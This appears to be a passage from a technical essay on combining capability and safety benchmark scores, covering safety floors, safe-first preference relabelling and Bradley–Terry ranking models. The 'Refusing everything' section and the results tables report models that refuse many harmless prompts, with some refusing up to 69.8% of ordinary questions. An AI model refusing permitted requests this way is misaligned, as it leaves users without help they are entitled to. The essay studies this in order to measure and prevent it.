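The averages also hide declines on some tasks. *Olmo 3* reports that the optimized web mixture lowered the average loss by 0.056 compared with the natural proportions, and by 0.209 on the task that gained most. But 13 of the 54 tasks in this comparison got worse, though none by more than 0.035. This seems a good trade when all the tasks test ordinary capabilities, but it would be harder to accept if one of the 13 were a test of weapons-related requests. The average alone would not show which was the case. The choice of tasks also matters, because the method produced mixtures that favored question answering, mathematics or code when the team switched to sets of tasks that emphasized those abilities.

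The team used the formula for only some of its choices. When it mixed code with web text, it fixed the share of code at 25% and optimized only the programming languages within that share. For the next stage of training, it tested 25 sources of mathematical text in 80 short runs, most of which compared a source mixed with web text against the starting model or against web text alone. It then combined the sources that looked promising into full mixtures, which it tested and revised over five rounds. It also built its nine mixtures of preference data by hand. In such cases, the developers judge how much a gain on one benchmark should count against a loss on another, and people outside the team can't easily check that judgment.

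Even pretraining data can be chosen without averaging losses. Some methods estimate how much each training example helps each task, then choose examples by a vote across tasks.

### Rescaling the scores

When benchmarks have different units, developers often rescale the scores before averaging them. Min–max rescaling replaces each score with

(*x*ᵢ(*d*) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest scores of any candidate on that benchmark. The worst dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1. For Example One, the results are:

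| Benchmark | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 (capability) | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| K2 (capability) | 1 | 0.86 | 0 |
| K3 (capability) | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| S1 (refusing harmful requests) | 0 | 1 | 0.93 |
| S2 (answering harmless requests) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.29 |

B still ranks first, but A now ranks above C. The scores on S1 range over 28 points and those on K3 over only 5, and rescaling makes both ranges equal to 1. A point on K3 then counts as much as 5.6 points on S1, so A's weak refusals count against it much less than before.

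A z-score measures how far a dataset is from the average candidate, in standard deviations:

*z*ᵢ(*d*) = (*x*ᵢ(*d*) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where μᵢ is the candidates' mean score on the benchmark and σᵢ is their standard deviation. The average z-scores are 0.09 for A, 0.57 for B and −0.66 for C, which gives the same order as min–max rescaling.

Both methods assume that the typical spread between candidates matters equally on every benchmark, and there is usually no reason to believe this. With the Llama-3.1-8B results of Wang, Chen and colleagues, for example, min–max rescaling would make 2 points of general ability worth as much as 48 points of resistance to attack. If the 2 points are mostly noise, rescaling can magnify that noise enough to cancel a large, real difference in safety.

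The rescaled scores also depend on which datasets are being compared, because the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation are all calculated from those datasets. A developer can avoid both problems by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, for example at the score for random guessing and at a perfect score. The developer still has to decide whether half of one scale is worth half of another, but a dataset's rescaled scores won't change when other candidates are added or removed.

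### The worst-case rule

The worst-case rule, or *max-min*, judges each dataset by its lowest score. The developer chooses the dataset *d* for which

minᵢ *x*ᵢ(*d*)

is highest. A high score on one benchmark can't make up for a low score on another, so the rule sounds like a cautious choice.

With the raw scores of Example One, the worst-case rule selects A, whose lowest score is 50, compared with 47 for B and 45 for C. All three lowest scores are on K3, the hardest capability test, so the safety benchmarks don't affect the result. The developer ends up with the model that refuses the fewest harmful requests because it is slightly better at K3.

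Max-min needs a different kind of comparability from the mean. It assumes the developer can tell which of two scores on different benchmarks is worse, for example that 50 on K3 is worse than 60 on S1. This makes the rule sensitive to the difficulty of each test. If K3 were easier and every dataset scored 30 points more on it, the lowest scores would be 60 for A, 61 for B and 55 for C, so B would win. The same change would not affect the ranking by the mean.

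After min–max rescaling, the lowest scores are 0 for A, 0.40 for B and 0 for C, so B wins. But with this rescaling, a dataset gets 0 if it comes last on any benchmark, even by a tenth of a point. With twenty benchmarks, each of the three datasets would probably come last on at least one, and all three would tie at 0. Z-scores are less crude, and B wins with them too, since the minimums are −1.41 for A, −0.16 for B and −1.40 for C.

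Max-min also works poorly when there are many benchmarks and they measure ordinary capabilities. If the *Olmo 3* team had judged its web mixture by the task that lost the most compared with the natural proportions, it would have kept the natural proportions and missed gains on most of the 54 tasks.

A worst-case rule makes more sense within safety, where several scores can have the same unit and a similar meaning. If a model refuses 99% of requests about fraud but 20% of requests about weapons, the average of about 60% isn't a useful measure of its safety. A developer could use the lowest refusal rate across categories of harmful requests as the safety score, then combine that score with capability by a different rule. Small categories need care because their scores are noisier, and the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low.

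### Safety floors

A *safety floor* is a minimum safety score. The developer first rejects every dataset that falls below it, then chooses the most capable of the rest:

maximize K(*d*) among the datasets with S(*d*) ≥ *t*

where K is a capability score, S is a safety score and *t* is the floor.

In Example One, let K be the average of the three capability benchmarks and S the score on S1. K is 60.7 for A, 58.7 for B and 53.3 for C. With a floor of 80 on S, A fails, and B wins because it is the more capable of the other two. With a floor of 55, all three datasets pass and A wins. B wins with any floor above 60 and up to 88, and no dataset passes a floor above 88.

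A safety floor doesn't require an exchange rate between safety and capability, or even that a point of safety have the same value everywhere on the scale. But the developer needs to know what the threshold means, which is hard to learn from a benchmark. Refusing 80% of the requests in a public test doesn't guarantee any particular refusal rate on the requests that users will send. A modest option is to set the floor at the score of the model already in use, so that the new data at least doesn't make the model less safe by that measure.

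A floor also treats a dataset that just misses it like one that fails completely, which matters because benchmark scores are noisy. On a test with 320 requests, such as the version of HarmBench described earlier, a model with a true refusal rate of 80% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so its measured score would fall below a floor of 80% roughly half the time. If the developer wants no more than a 5% chance of passing a model whose true rate is below 80%, the measured score has to be at least 84%.

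A softer version subtracts a penalty for each point below the floor, so that the score becomes

K(*d*) − λ · max(0, *t* − S(*d*)).

With a floor of 80, A is 20 points short and scores 60.7 − 20λ, while B keeps its 58.7, so B scores higher for any λ above 0.1. Unlike a weighted mean, this rule gives no extra credit for safety above the floor. Safe RLHF, a reinforcement learning method, uses a related idea. It maximizes a helpfulness score subject to an average harm score staying at or below a set limit, and adjusts the size of the penalty as training proceeds.

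Neither the *Olmix* formula nor the version that the *Olmo 3* team used for pretraining includes a safety floor, but both set a hard limit on how often the mixture can repeat a domain. The team treated licences in a similar way. SwallowCode, a public dataset of rewritten Python code, raised the HumanEval score by 10.3 points in a short trial. The team wanted a permissive licence, so it made its own version and used that in the final mixture, even though it raised the score by only 5.0 points in a trial of similar size. An average of benchmark scores would have favored the original, so developers evidently use rules that no benchmark gain can override when the constraint matters enough to them.

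Adding a safety floor to the *Olmix* formula would be mathematically easy. The predicted losses are convex functions of the shares, so any local minimum is also the overall minimum, and this would remain true if the predicted loss on a safety task had to stay below some limit. Finding a safety task on which a model with 30 million parameters gives a meaningful result would be much harder.

The experiments with the repetition limit also suggest how a developer might apply such a floor. Chen and colleagues tried enforcing the limit on the trial mixtures, on the final choice, or on both. When they enforced it only on the trials, the final mixture repeated one domain five times, exceeding the limit of four. Enforcing it only on the final choice gave a lower average loss than enforcing it on both (0.765 compared with 0.786), probably because the unrestricted trials covered more possible mixtures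 and so led to better predictions. If the same holds for safety, developers would do better to include mixtures that might fail the floor in their small trials and apply the floor only when choosing the final mixture.

### Comparing safety first

A *lexicographic* rule compares datasets on safety and looks at capability only to break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Dataset X ranks above Y if

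S(X) > S(Y), or S(X) = S(Y) and K(X) > K(Y).

With S1 as the safety score, the rule ranks B first, then C, then A in Example One. It assumes that no gain in capability is worth even the smallest loss of safety. The two scores don't need comparable units, because the rule never adds them.

Few developers would accept that assumption if they saw it applied. Suppose B scored 85 on S1 instead of 88. C would then win by one point, even though B leads by 8, 6 and 2 points on the capability benchmarks and by 5 on S2. Real scores rarely tie exactly, so capability would almost never affect the choice, while noise in a single refusal test often would.

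Treating small gaps as ties helps here. With a 4-point margin, B and C tie on safety, and B wins on capability. But as with K3 earlier, such a margin doesn't always produce a ranking. Capping the safety score avoids this problem. The developer compares min(S(*d*), *t*) first and capability second, so all datasets at or above *t* count as equally safe. If at least one dataset reaches *t*, this gives the same choice as a safety floor. If none does, it selects the safest dataset, whereas a floor would select none. This seems the most practical of the safety-first rules considered here.

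### Safety-first rules for preference pairs

Developers can also apply a safety-first rule inside a dataset by changing which answer in each preference pair counts as "chosen". This requires separate labels for helpfulness and safety, which the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF provides. Its labels show which of two answers is more helpful, which is less harmful, and whether each is safe.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, tested a simple version called "DPO-safe-first", which chooses the more helpful answer if both are safe and the less harmful one otherwise. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, use a similar procedure. They swap the labels if the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, and they drop the pair if both are unsafe.

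| More helpful answer | Other answer | Safe-first relabelling | Swap and drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keep the order | Keep the order |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep the order | Keep the order |
| Unsafe | Safe | Reverse the order | Reverse the order |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Choose the less harmful answer | Drop the pair |

The two procedures differ only in the last row. In that row, relabelling still marks an unsafe answer as chosen, so training raises its probability relative to the other unsafe answer. A developer who wants the model to give neither answer has good reason to drop the pair.

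Liang and colleagues compared safe-first relabelling with four other methods. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers also measured how often each model answered 817 ordinary questions from TruthfulQA instead of refusing. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Ordinary questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
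| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 93.5% |
| Safe-first relabelling | 5.60 | 6.53 | 93.3% |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 89.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 78.8% |
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 81.1% |

BFPO is a variant of DPO that builds both kinds of label into the training objective. The paper's own preference-vector method trains one model for each goal and one against it, then adds the difference between each pair's parameters to the starting model. Reward Soup uses reinforcement learning to train one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averages their parameters.

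Safe-first relabelling came fourth out of five on harmlessness with all three models in the study, though it did improve on the starting point. With Llama-3.2-3B, the harmlessness score rose from −2.27 to −0.17 and the helpfulness score from 0.25 to 0.89, as measured by a separate scoring model. So giving safety absolute priority in the labels made the model safer, but did not make it always put safety first.

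The methods in the table also differ in how they train, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labelling rule. Safe RLHF took 19 hours and Reward Soup took 31, while relabelling took one. The ranking also depends on the metric. On Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic language, safe-first relabelling scored best of the five for Llama-3.1-8B and Safe RLHF scored worst. A polite answer to a dangerous request can do well on such a test, so it is a poor basis for a safety floor.

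Nguyen and colleagues derive their procedure from a helpfulness reward *r*, with a constant penalty *C* subtracted if the answer is unsafe. An unsafe answer then beats a safe one only if its helpfulness reward is higher by more than *C*. When *C* is very large, this never happens, and the reward becomes lexicographic. But a large *C* makes training unstable, because the loss contains a factor that grows or shrinks exponentially with *C*. Their procedure instead builds the priority on safety into the data by swapping and dropping pairs. They can then use a moderate *C*, only to widen the gap between safe and unsafe answers.

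They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, on about 27,000 pairs. On both, their method had a higher helpfulness score and a larger share of harmless answers than ordinary fine-tuning, Safe RLHF and two other safety methods. For the Llama model, a different AI judge gave the same overall result. SafeDPO, one of the rival methods, also reverses pairs in which the unsafe answer is more helpful, so the improvement over it probably comes more from the new loss function than from the swap. The paper's ablations vary the penalty and the weighting of pairs but don't isolate the effect of swapping and dropping.

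More pressure toward safety didn't always help. On the Qwen model, 30 worked best among values of *C* from 5 to 50, and values of 40 or more made the model less helpful without making it more harmless. Putting much more weight on the pairs in which a safe answer beats an unsafe one made both the helpfulness and harmlessness scores collapse. The researchers suggest that the other pairs help keep training stable, so a developer who kept only the safety-relevant pairs might get a model that is both less helpful and less harmless.

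### Refusing everything

A model can do well on tests of harmful requests by refusing everything, so a rule that puts safety first may reward a useless model. A safety floor based only on these tests may do the same, because a model that refuses everything always passes it.

Preference data can push a model a long way in this direction. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, compared two ways of making preference pairs for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model they had already trained to reason about safety policies before answering. The standard way works like the Self+RM recipe described earlier, but uses a safety classifier to pick the best and worst answers. Because the model was already fairly safe, even the rejected answers mostly followed the policies. In their own recipe, another model adds a misleading statement to the prompt, which leads the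 model in training to write a clearly worse answer to use as the rejected one.

Before preference training, the model gave safe answers to 96.00% of the prompts from BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, and answered 91.84% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. With the standard pairs, safety reached 100%, but the share of harmless prompts answered fell as low as 51.82%. With the researchers' recipe, the two figures were 97.04% and 80.67%. A developer who compared safety first would choose the standard pairs and could end up with a model that refuses almost half of the harmless prompts.

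The usual response is to add a second floor, for over-refusal. If this floor requires the model to answer at least 80% of the harmless prompts, the standard pairs fail and the researchers' recipe passes. With a floor of 85%, both fail, and the developer would do better to skip this round of preference training. The recipe's score is too close to 80% for its pass to be reliable, since a score near that level on 250 prompts has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

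In Example One, floors of 80 on both S1 and S2 exclude A and leave B and C. B is the more capable of the two. A dataset that taught the model to refuse everything would score 100 on S1 and 0 on S2. It would win under a lexicographic rule that compares S1 first, but the floor on S2 would exclude it.

Ordinary capability benchmarks cannot replace the second floor. With the recipe from Kumarage and colleagues, over-refusal accuracy fell by 11 points, while accuracy on a sample of MMLU fell only from 34.51% to 33.07%.

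General helpfulness scores may also miss the problem. Liang and colleagues tried a version of their preference vectors that used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, it did better on both of the scores they were trying to improve, 2.47 against 2.00 for helpfulness and 5.93 against 3.25 for harmlessness. But it also refused 69.8% of the ordinary TruthfulQA questions, compared with 10.1% for the DPO version. Every sensible rule for combining only the helpfulness and harmlessness scores would prefer the reinforcement-learning version, so changing the rule can't make up for leaving out a benchmark that measures these refusals.

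*DOG-DPO* reports a similar case. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rival selection method called SDPO reduced attack success to zero on three benchmarks, but the resulting model refused 39% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. The paper's overall score doesn't include that refusal rate.

Each additional floor makes an acceptable dataset more likely to fail because of noise. If noise gives the dataset a 10% chance of failing each of five floors, and the errors are independent, it has a 41% chance of failing at least one. The developer can reduce this risk by using larger tests and more training runs, or by setting floors only for the few failures that no gain elsewhere could excuse. A floor for refusing harmful requests also needs a floor for over-refusal, because otherwise the easiest way to pass is to refuse too much.

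## Bradley–Terry and other paired-comparison models

Paired-comparison models use only which of two datasets scored higher on each benchmark. They therefore don't require an exchange rate between benchmarks, as a weighted mean does, or a threshold that the developer can defend, as a safety floor does. The best known is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo proposed in the late 1920s to rate chess players and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. It is now a standard way to rank language models.

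### From scores to contests

To use such a model, the developer treats each benchmark as a small tournament in which every pair of datasets meets once and the higher score wins. With *m* datasets and *n* benchmarks, there are *n* × *m*(*m* − 1)/2 contests. Example One has 15, with these results:

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
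| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

A is the Condorcet winner, but B has more wins in total, because it beats C on every benchmark.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives each dataset *i* a positive number γᵢ, its strength, and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

A dataset with three times its rival's strength therefore wins three contests in four on average. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the developer can set any one strength to 1. Odds also multiply, so if the odds are 3 to 1 that X beats Y and 2 to 1 that Y beats Z, they are 6 to 1 that X beats Z.

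To estimate the strengths, let *w*ᵢⱼ be the number of benchmarks on which *i* beats *j*, and let *n*ᵢⱼ be the number on which the two meet. If the contests are independent, the logarithm of the probability of the observed results (the log-likelihood) is, apart from a constant,

ℓ = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ · ln(γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)),

summed over all ordered pairs. The best-fitting strengths are the ones that make ℓ as large as possible. Differentiating ℓ with respect to ln γᵢ and setting the result to zero gives one equation for each dataset:

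*w*ᵢ = Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ · γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ),

where *w*ᵢ is the dataset's total number of wins. The left side is the number of wins observed and the right side is the number expected under the model, so the fitted strengths make the two equal for every dataset.

These equations rarely have a neat solution, but Zermelo found a simple way to solve them by repetition. Start with every strength at 1, then replace each one with

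γᵢ ← *w*ᵢ / Σⱼ [*n*ᵢⱼ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)]

and repeat until the numbers stop changing. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that this always converges but can be slow. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) introduced a variant that was faster in every case it tested, often by a wide margin. The speed matters for thousands of tennis players, but hardly for a handful of datasets.

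### The strengths in Example One

With C's strength set to 1, the first round of Zermelo's method gives A a strength of 3 and B a strength of 3.5. The second round gives about 3.5 for A and 4.4 for B, and the strengths converge to 3.46 for A and 4.69 for B. So B ranks first, A second and C third.

| Contest | Observed wins | Expected wins under the model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3–2 | 2.12–2.88 |
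| A against C | 3–2 | 3.88–1.12 |
| B against C | 5–0 | 4.12–0.88 |

The model matches each dataset's total wins but not the results of any of the three pairings. It puts A's chance of beating B at 3.46/(3.46 + 4.69) = 0.42, although A won three of their five contests.

The misfit comes from an assumption called strong stochastic transitivity. If X has at least an even chance against Y, and Y has at least an even chance against Z, then X's chance against Z must be at least as high as the higher of those two chances. A beat B on three of five benchmarks and B beat C on all five, so under this assumption A should also beat C on all five, but it won on only three. The model has two free strengths to describe three pairings, so it can't match all three win rates here. With nine datasets, it would have eight free strengths for 36 pairings. The transitivity assumption also means that no set of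 strengths can represent a cycle of majorities.

### Why the order is the Borda order

In Example One, the datasets with more wins have higher strengths. This is because the Bradley–Terry model always ranks datasets by total wins when every pair of datasets is compared on every benchmark.

The proof takes only a few lines. With *n* benchmarks, every pair meets *n* times, so the equation for dataset *i* becomes

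*w*ᵢ = *n* · Σⱼ γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

Suppose X has a higher strength than Y. X's expected share of wins against any third dataset Z is higher than Y's, because γ/(γ + γ_Z) rises with γ. When X and Y are compared with each other, X's expected share is above one half and Y's is below it. Every term in X's sum is therefore larger than the matching term in Y's, so X has more expected wins. Expected wins equal observed wins, so X also has more observed wins. If the strengths are equal, the same comparison shows that the wins are equal. Ranking by strength therefore gives the same order as ranking by observed wins.

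The *Borda count* also scores datasets by total wins, giving a dataset one point on each benchmark for every rival it beats. A gets 2 points on each capability benchmark and none on the safety benchmarks, for a total of 6. B gets 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7, and C gets 2. Ranking by average place gives the same order, since each place higher is worth one point. B's average place is 1.6, A's is 1.8 and C's is 2.6.

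A developer with a complete table can therefore get the Bradley–Terry order by counting wins, without fitting the model. This order also has the drawbacks of the Borda count. For example, it can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first, as happens here with A. B overtakes A only because of its five wins over C, a dataset nobody would choose, so withdrawing C could change the choice.

The proof assumes that every pair is compared equally often. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a study of websites that rank AI models by users' votes, points out that the two orders may differ when this isn't the case.

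### The same result in preference training

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a similar theorem about reward models. Developers usually train a reward model by fitting Bradley–Terry strengths to people's choices between pairs of answers. If the choices depend on something missing from the model's input, such as who made them or which goal that person had in mind, then the fitted strengths rank answers by Borda count. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited and that all pairs are compared equally often. It also holds when the fit includes a small penalty on large strengths.

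In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They measured how often each model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one.

| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs | 52.4% | 72.6% |
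| Harmlessness pairs | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Mixing the two goals produced a reward model that still preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. The researchers attribute this to the Borda count, since a harmful answer can gain enough on helpfulness to offset its loss on harmlessness. The experiment shows that a single set of strengths covering both goals can favor harmful answers, but it doesn't show that another way of combining the pairs would do better.

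They also had the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. Judging answers by the low end of that range cut harmful preferences to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while agreement on helpfulness was 66.2%. This resembles the worst-case rule. A developer could likewise check how widely a dataset's results vary before trusting its overall strength.

### Thurstone's model and Plackett–Luce

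The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a similar model in 1927, starting from errors of judgment. Each item has a true strength μᵢ, but in any one contest an observer sees that strength plus a random error. The item that appears stronger wins. If the errors are independent and normal with the same variance σ², then

P(*i* beats *j*) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model follows from the same story if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities.

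The choice between the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models seldom matters much. Fitted to Example One, Thurstone's model gives A a 0.41 chance of beating B, compared with 0.42 under Bradley–Terry. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the two fits are usually very similar. In *DashArena* (2026), a test of how well language models build interactive dashboards, Bradley–Terry, Thurstone and a simple average of win rates all ranked eight systems in the same order. Like Bradley–Terry, Thurstone's model with equal variances assumes strong stochastic transitivity, so switching to it does not fix the misfit in Example One.

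The *Plackett–Luce* model describes whole rankings instead of pairs. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, where the first place goes to each dataset with probability proportional to its strength, the second place goes to one of the rest in the same way, and so on. The probability of the order A, B, C is

[γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B + γ_C)] × [γ_B / (γ_B + γ_C)].

Plackett–Luce suits benchmarks well, because each one produces a whole ranking. In Example One, three benchmarks give the order A, B, C and two give B, C, A. The best fit has strengths of about 2.22 for A, 3.63 for B and 1 for C, so B wins again. Although A came first on three of the five benchmarks, the model gives it only a 0.32 chance of first place, because its two last places count heavily against it. Unlike Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce can depart from the Borda order even when the table is complete.

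### Ties and covariates

The simplest way to handle a tie is to give each side half a win. Suppose the developer treats gaps of less than 4 points as ties, as before. B then leads A by 3.5 wins to 1.5, and the totals become 4.5 for A, 7.5 for B and 3 for C. A's estimated chance of beating B falls from 0.42 to 0.29. The Borda result still holds if the Borda count also gives half a point for a tie.

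Other methods estimate the probability of a tie. In the Rao–Kupper model,

P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + νγⱼ),

where ν is at least 1 and whatever probability remains after both sides' chances of winning is the chance of a tie. Davidson's model makes a tie proportional to ν√(γᵢγⱼ), so ties are likeliest between equals. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, applied both to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. With one tie parameter for all pairs, the errors for ties exceeded 10%. Letting the parameter vary between pairs reduced them about a hundredfold. That needs a lot of data, and a developer with a dozen benchmarks would do better with half-wins.

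A model can also include *covariates*, which are known features of each contest. If *x* is 1 for a safety benchmark and 0 for a capability benchmark, each dataset can have a basic strength *u*ᵢ and a safety adjustment *v*ᵢ:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ) + *x*(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ)])).

The model with this covariate fits Example One much better, because A is first on capability and last on safety. But it produces two rankings, and the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each.

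### Missing results

The best reason to fit a Bradley–Terry model instead of counting wins is that the table of results is incomplete. A benchmark may have been too expensive to run on every dataset, or some results may come from an older set of trials. Raw win rates can then mislead, because some datasets were compared with weaker alternatives than others were.

This example keeps the strengths from Example One and adds two datasets, D and E. The developer compares D only with B, and D wins half of the comparisons. The developer compares E only with C, and E wins three quarters. E has the higher win rate, but D's strength is 4.69, the same as B's, while E's is 3. The model also gives D a 0.61 chance of beating E, although the developer never compared them directly.

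This works only if the missing contests resemble the ones the developer has. Suppose the developer skips both safety benchmarks for A. A then wins all six of its remaining contests and looks unbeatable, and nothing in the remaining data shows that it would have come last on both missing tests. Missing safety results are probably the most dangerous kind to fill in this way, because safety tests are often the ones a capable dataset would lose.

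### When no finite estimate exists

If A wins every contest, raising its strength always improves the fit, so the best estimate is infinite. Lester Ford gave the general condition in 1957: finite estimates exist only if, however one divides the datasets into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Example One meets this condition because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A at least once each. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler considers the same problem for versions with ties.

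The condition fails, for example, when one dataset dominates all the others. The developer can then see which dataset is best, but not by how much. A common fix is to subtract a small penalty for large strengths. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for converting documents to HTML, subtracts 0.0005 times the sum of the squared log-strengths. Alternatively, the developer can use a Bayesian model, which starts with a prior distribution for the strengths. Some priors have the same effect as adding a few invented contests. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews both approaches. Neither would help with the missing safety results, because A would get a finite strength but still rank first.

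### Uncertainty and scale

Developers often convert the strengths to the scale used for chess ratings. A rating gap is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of strengths, so B is 53 points above A and 269 above C. The ratings describe how often a dataset wins, not by how much, so a dataset that won every benchmark by a tenth of a point would have a very high rating.

The model can also show how uncertain a ranking is, but the 15 contests of Example One are not 15 independent pieces of evidence, because if A beats B and B beats C on a benchmark, A must also beat C there. A sound way to estimate the uncertainty is to resample whole benchmarks. *AmbiHTMLBench* does the same with pages. It draws 1,113 pages at random with replacement, keeps all the comparisons for each page, refits the model, and repeats the process 2,000 times.

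For Example One, the answer can be calculated without a simulation. The developer draws five benchmarks with replacement, and A has more wins than B only if at least four of them are capability benchmarks. This happens 34% of the time, so B's lead is far from secure. More benchmarks would make the ranking more stable, though few developers have as many as 100 independent ones. *DashArena* ranked its eight systems on random subsets of its 120 tasks, and the average Kendall's tau with the full ranking was 0.81 for 25 tasks and 0.945 for 100.

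*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022) describes a version of the model that lets the user define a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. This is useful if the developer would otherwise choose between two datasets because one has a 0.52 chance of beating the other.

### A test on recommender algorithms

*Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to a problem much like the developer's. It compares 14 recommendation algorithms on 89 datasets of user data, treating the algorithms as candidates and the datasets as voters. It scores the algorithms by NDCG@10, which is higher when the right item appears nearer the top of a list of ten recommendations. Each result is an average over ten seeds, and two algorithms tie when their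 one-standard-deviation ranges overlap.

The algorithm EASEr had the highest mean score but came fifth under Bradley–Terry, which ranked Seq-KNN first. This is probably because a few large gaps in score can decide the mean, while Bradley–Terry ignores the size of gaps. The paper attributes such differences to Bradley–Terry taking opponents' strength into account, but that can't be right for the full comparison, in which every algorithm faced the same opponents and the order matched the order of total wins.

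To test consistency, the researchers took every set of three algorithms on every collection and checked whether the overall ranking had them in the right order. Without counting ties, Bradley–Terry ordered 51.0% of these triplets correctly, Plackett–Luce 50.3% and the mean 48.8%. Guessing would give about 17%. Bradley–Terry's average Kendall's tau with the individual rankings was 0.567, compared with 0.542 for the mean. These advantages are small, and the tests favor ordinal rules because they measure only order.

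The missing-data test is more impressive. As the researchers deleted more results at random, the share of correct triplets fell quickly for the mean but stayed almost constant for Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce. An algorithm's mean changes a lot if its results on easy collections are deleted, but its comparisons with other algorithms on the remaining collections don't change. However, random deletion is the favorable case, so the test is little evidence of how these models perform when a developer has skipped the safety tests for one dataset.

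The researchers also fitted the rankings to 79 collections and predicted the best algorithm on the other ten. Bradley–Terry's top choice was the best algorithm 24% of the time, compared with 2% for the mean and 28% for a version of Bradley–Terry with covariates. When the rankings were fitted to only 59 collections, Bradley–Terry was right 15% of the time, the mean 8% and the version with covariates 24%. The mean and Bradley–Terry both included an average of 3.32 of the true top five algorithms.

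Some of the remaining error comes from real differences between collections. SASRec, an algorithm that uses the order of a user's actions, came first on the 20 collections where order mattered most and tenth on those where it mattered least. ALS came eleventh on the first group and second on the other. An overall ranking puts SASRec third and ALS tenth, which is a poor guide to either kind of collection. An overall rank would be just as poor a guide to a dataset that is first on capability and last on safety.

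### Are benchmarks repeated contests?

The most basic objection is that the Bradley–Terry model treats benchmarks as repeated rounds of one contest, in which A has the same chance of beating B every time. But in Example One, A won all three capability tests and lost both safety tests, mostly for reasons other than luck. If the developer ran S1 again, A would almost certainly lose again. A's 0.42 chance is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer plans to draw a new benchmark at random from a similar mixture.

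Hamilton and colleagues describe a justification for the Bradley–Terry model that doesn't rely on repeated contests. Many tables of probabilities would reproduce each dataset's total wins, and the Bradley–Terry probabilities are the ones with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Roughly, they add as little as possible to what the totals imply. On this view, the strengths summarize the table, and the developer need not believe that each comparison is decided by a biased coin.

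This is a good reply to objections to the formula, but it assumes that the totals are the right thing to preserve. Two tables with the same totals give the same strengths, even if the individual pairings had different results. A developer may care that A beat B head to head, or that all of A's losses were on safety, but the totals don't include that information. The reply also doesn't justify using the 0.42 as a forecast. It seems best to use the strengths to rank datasets and to distrust the probabilities when the benchmarks measure different things.

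### The size of a win

The model gives A's 28-point loss to B on S1 the same weight as its 1-point win on K2. It therefore ranks A well above C, by 6 wins to 2, although C has the higher mean score, 65.2 against 63.4. If A had scored 85 on S1 instead of 60, the wins in the table would not have changed, but A's mean would have risen to 68.4, above C's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of the averages, even with unlimited data. They also found a condition under which Bradley–Terry does recover it. For benchmarks, this condition requires each dataset's scores to vary around their average in the same random way. That might be roughly true of several arithmetic tests, but it isn't true of Example One, where A's scores depend on whether the benchmark measures capability or safety.

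One argument for ignoring the size of a win is that it prevents a benchmark with an unusually wide range of scores from dominating the result. This argument is fair when the units are arbitrary but weaker for refusal rates, where a percentage point has a clear meaning.

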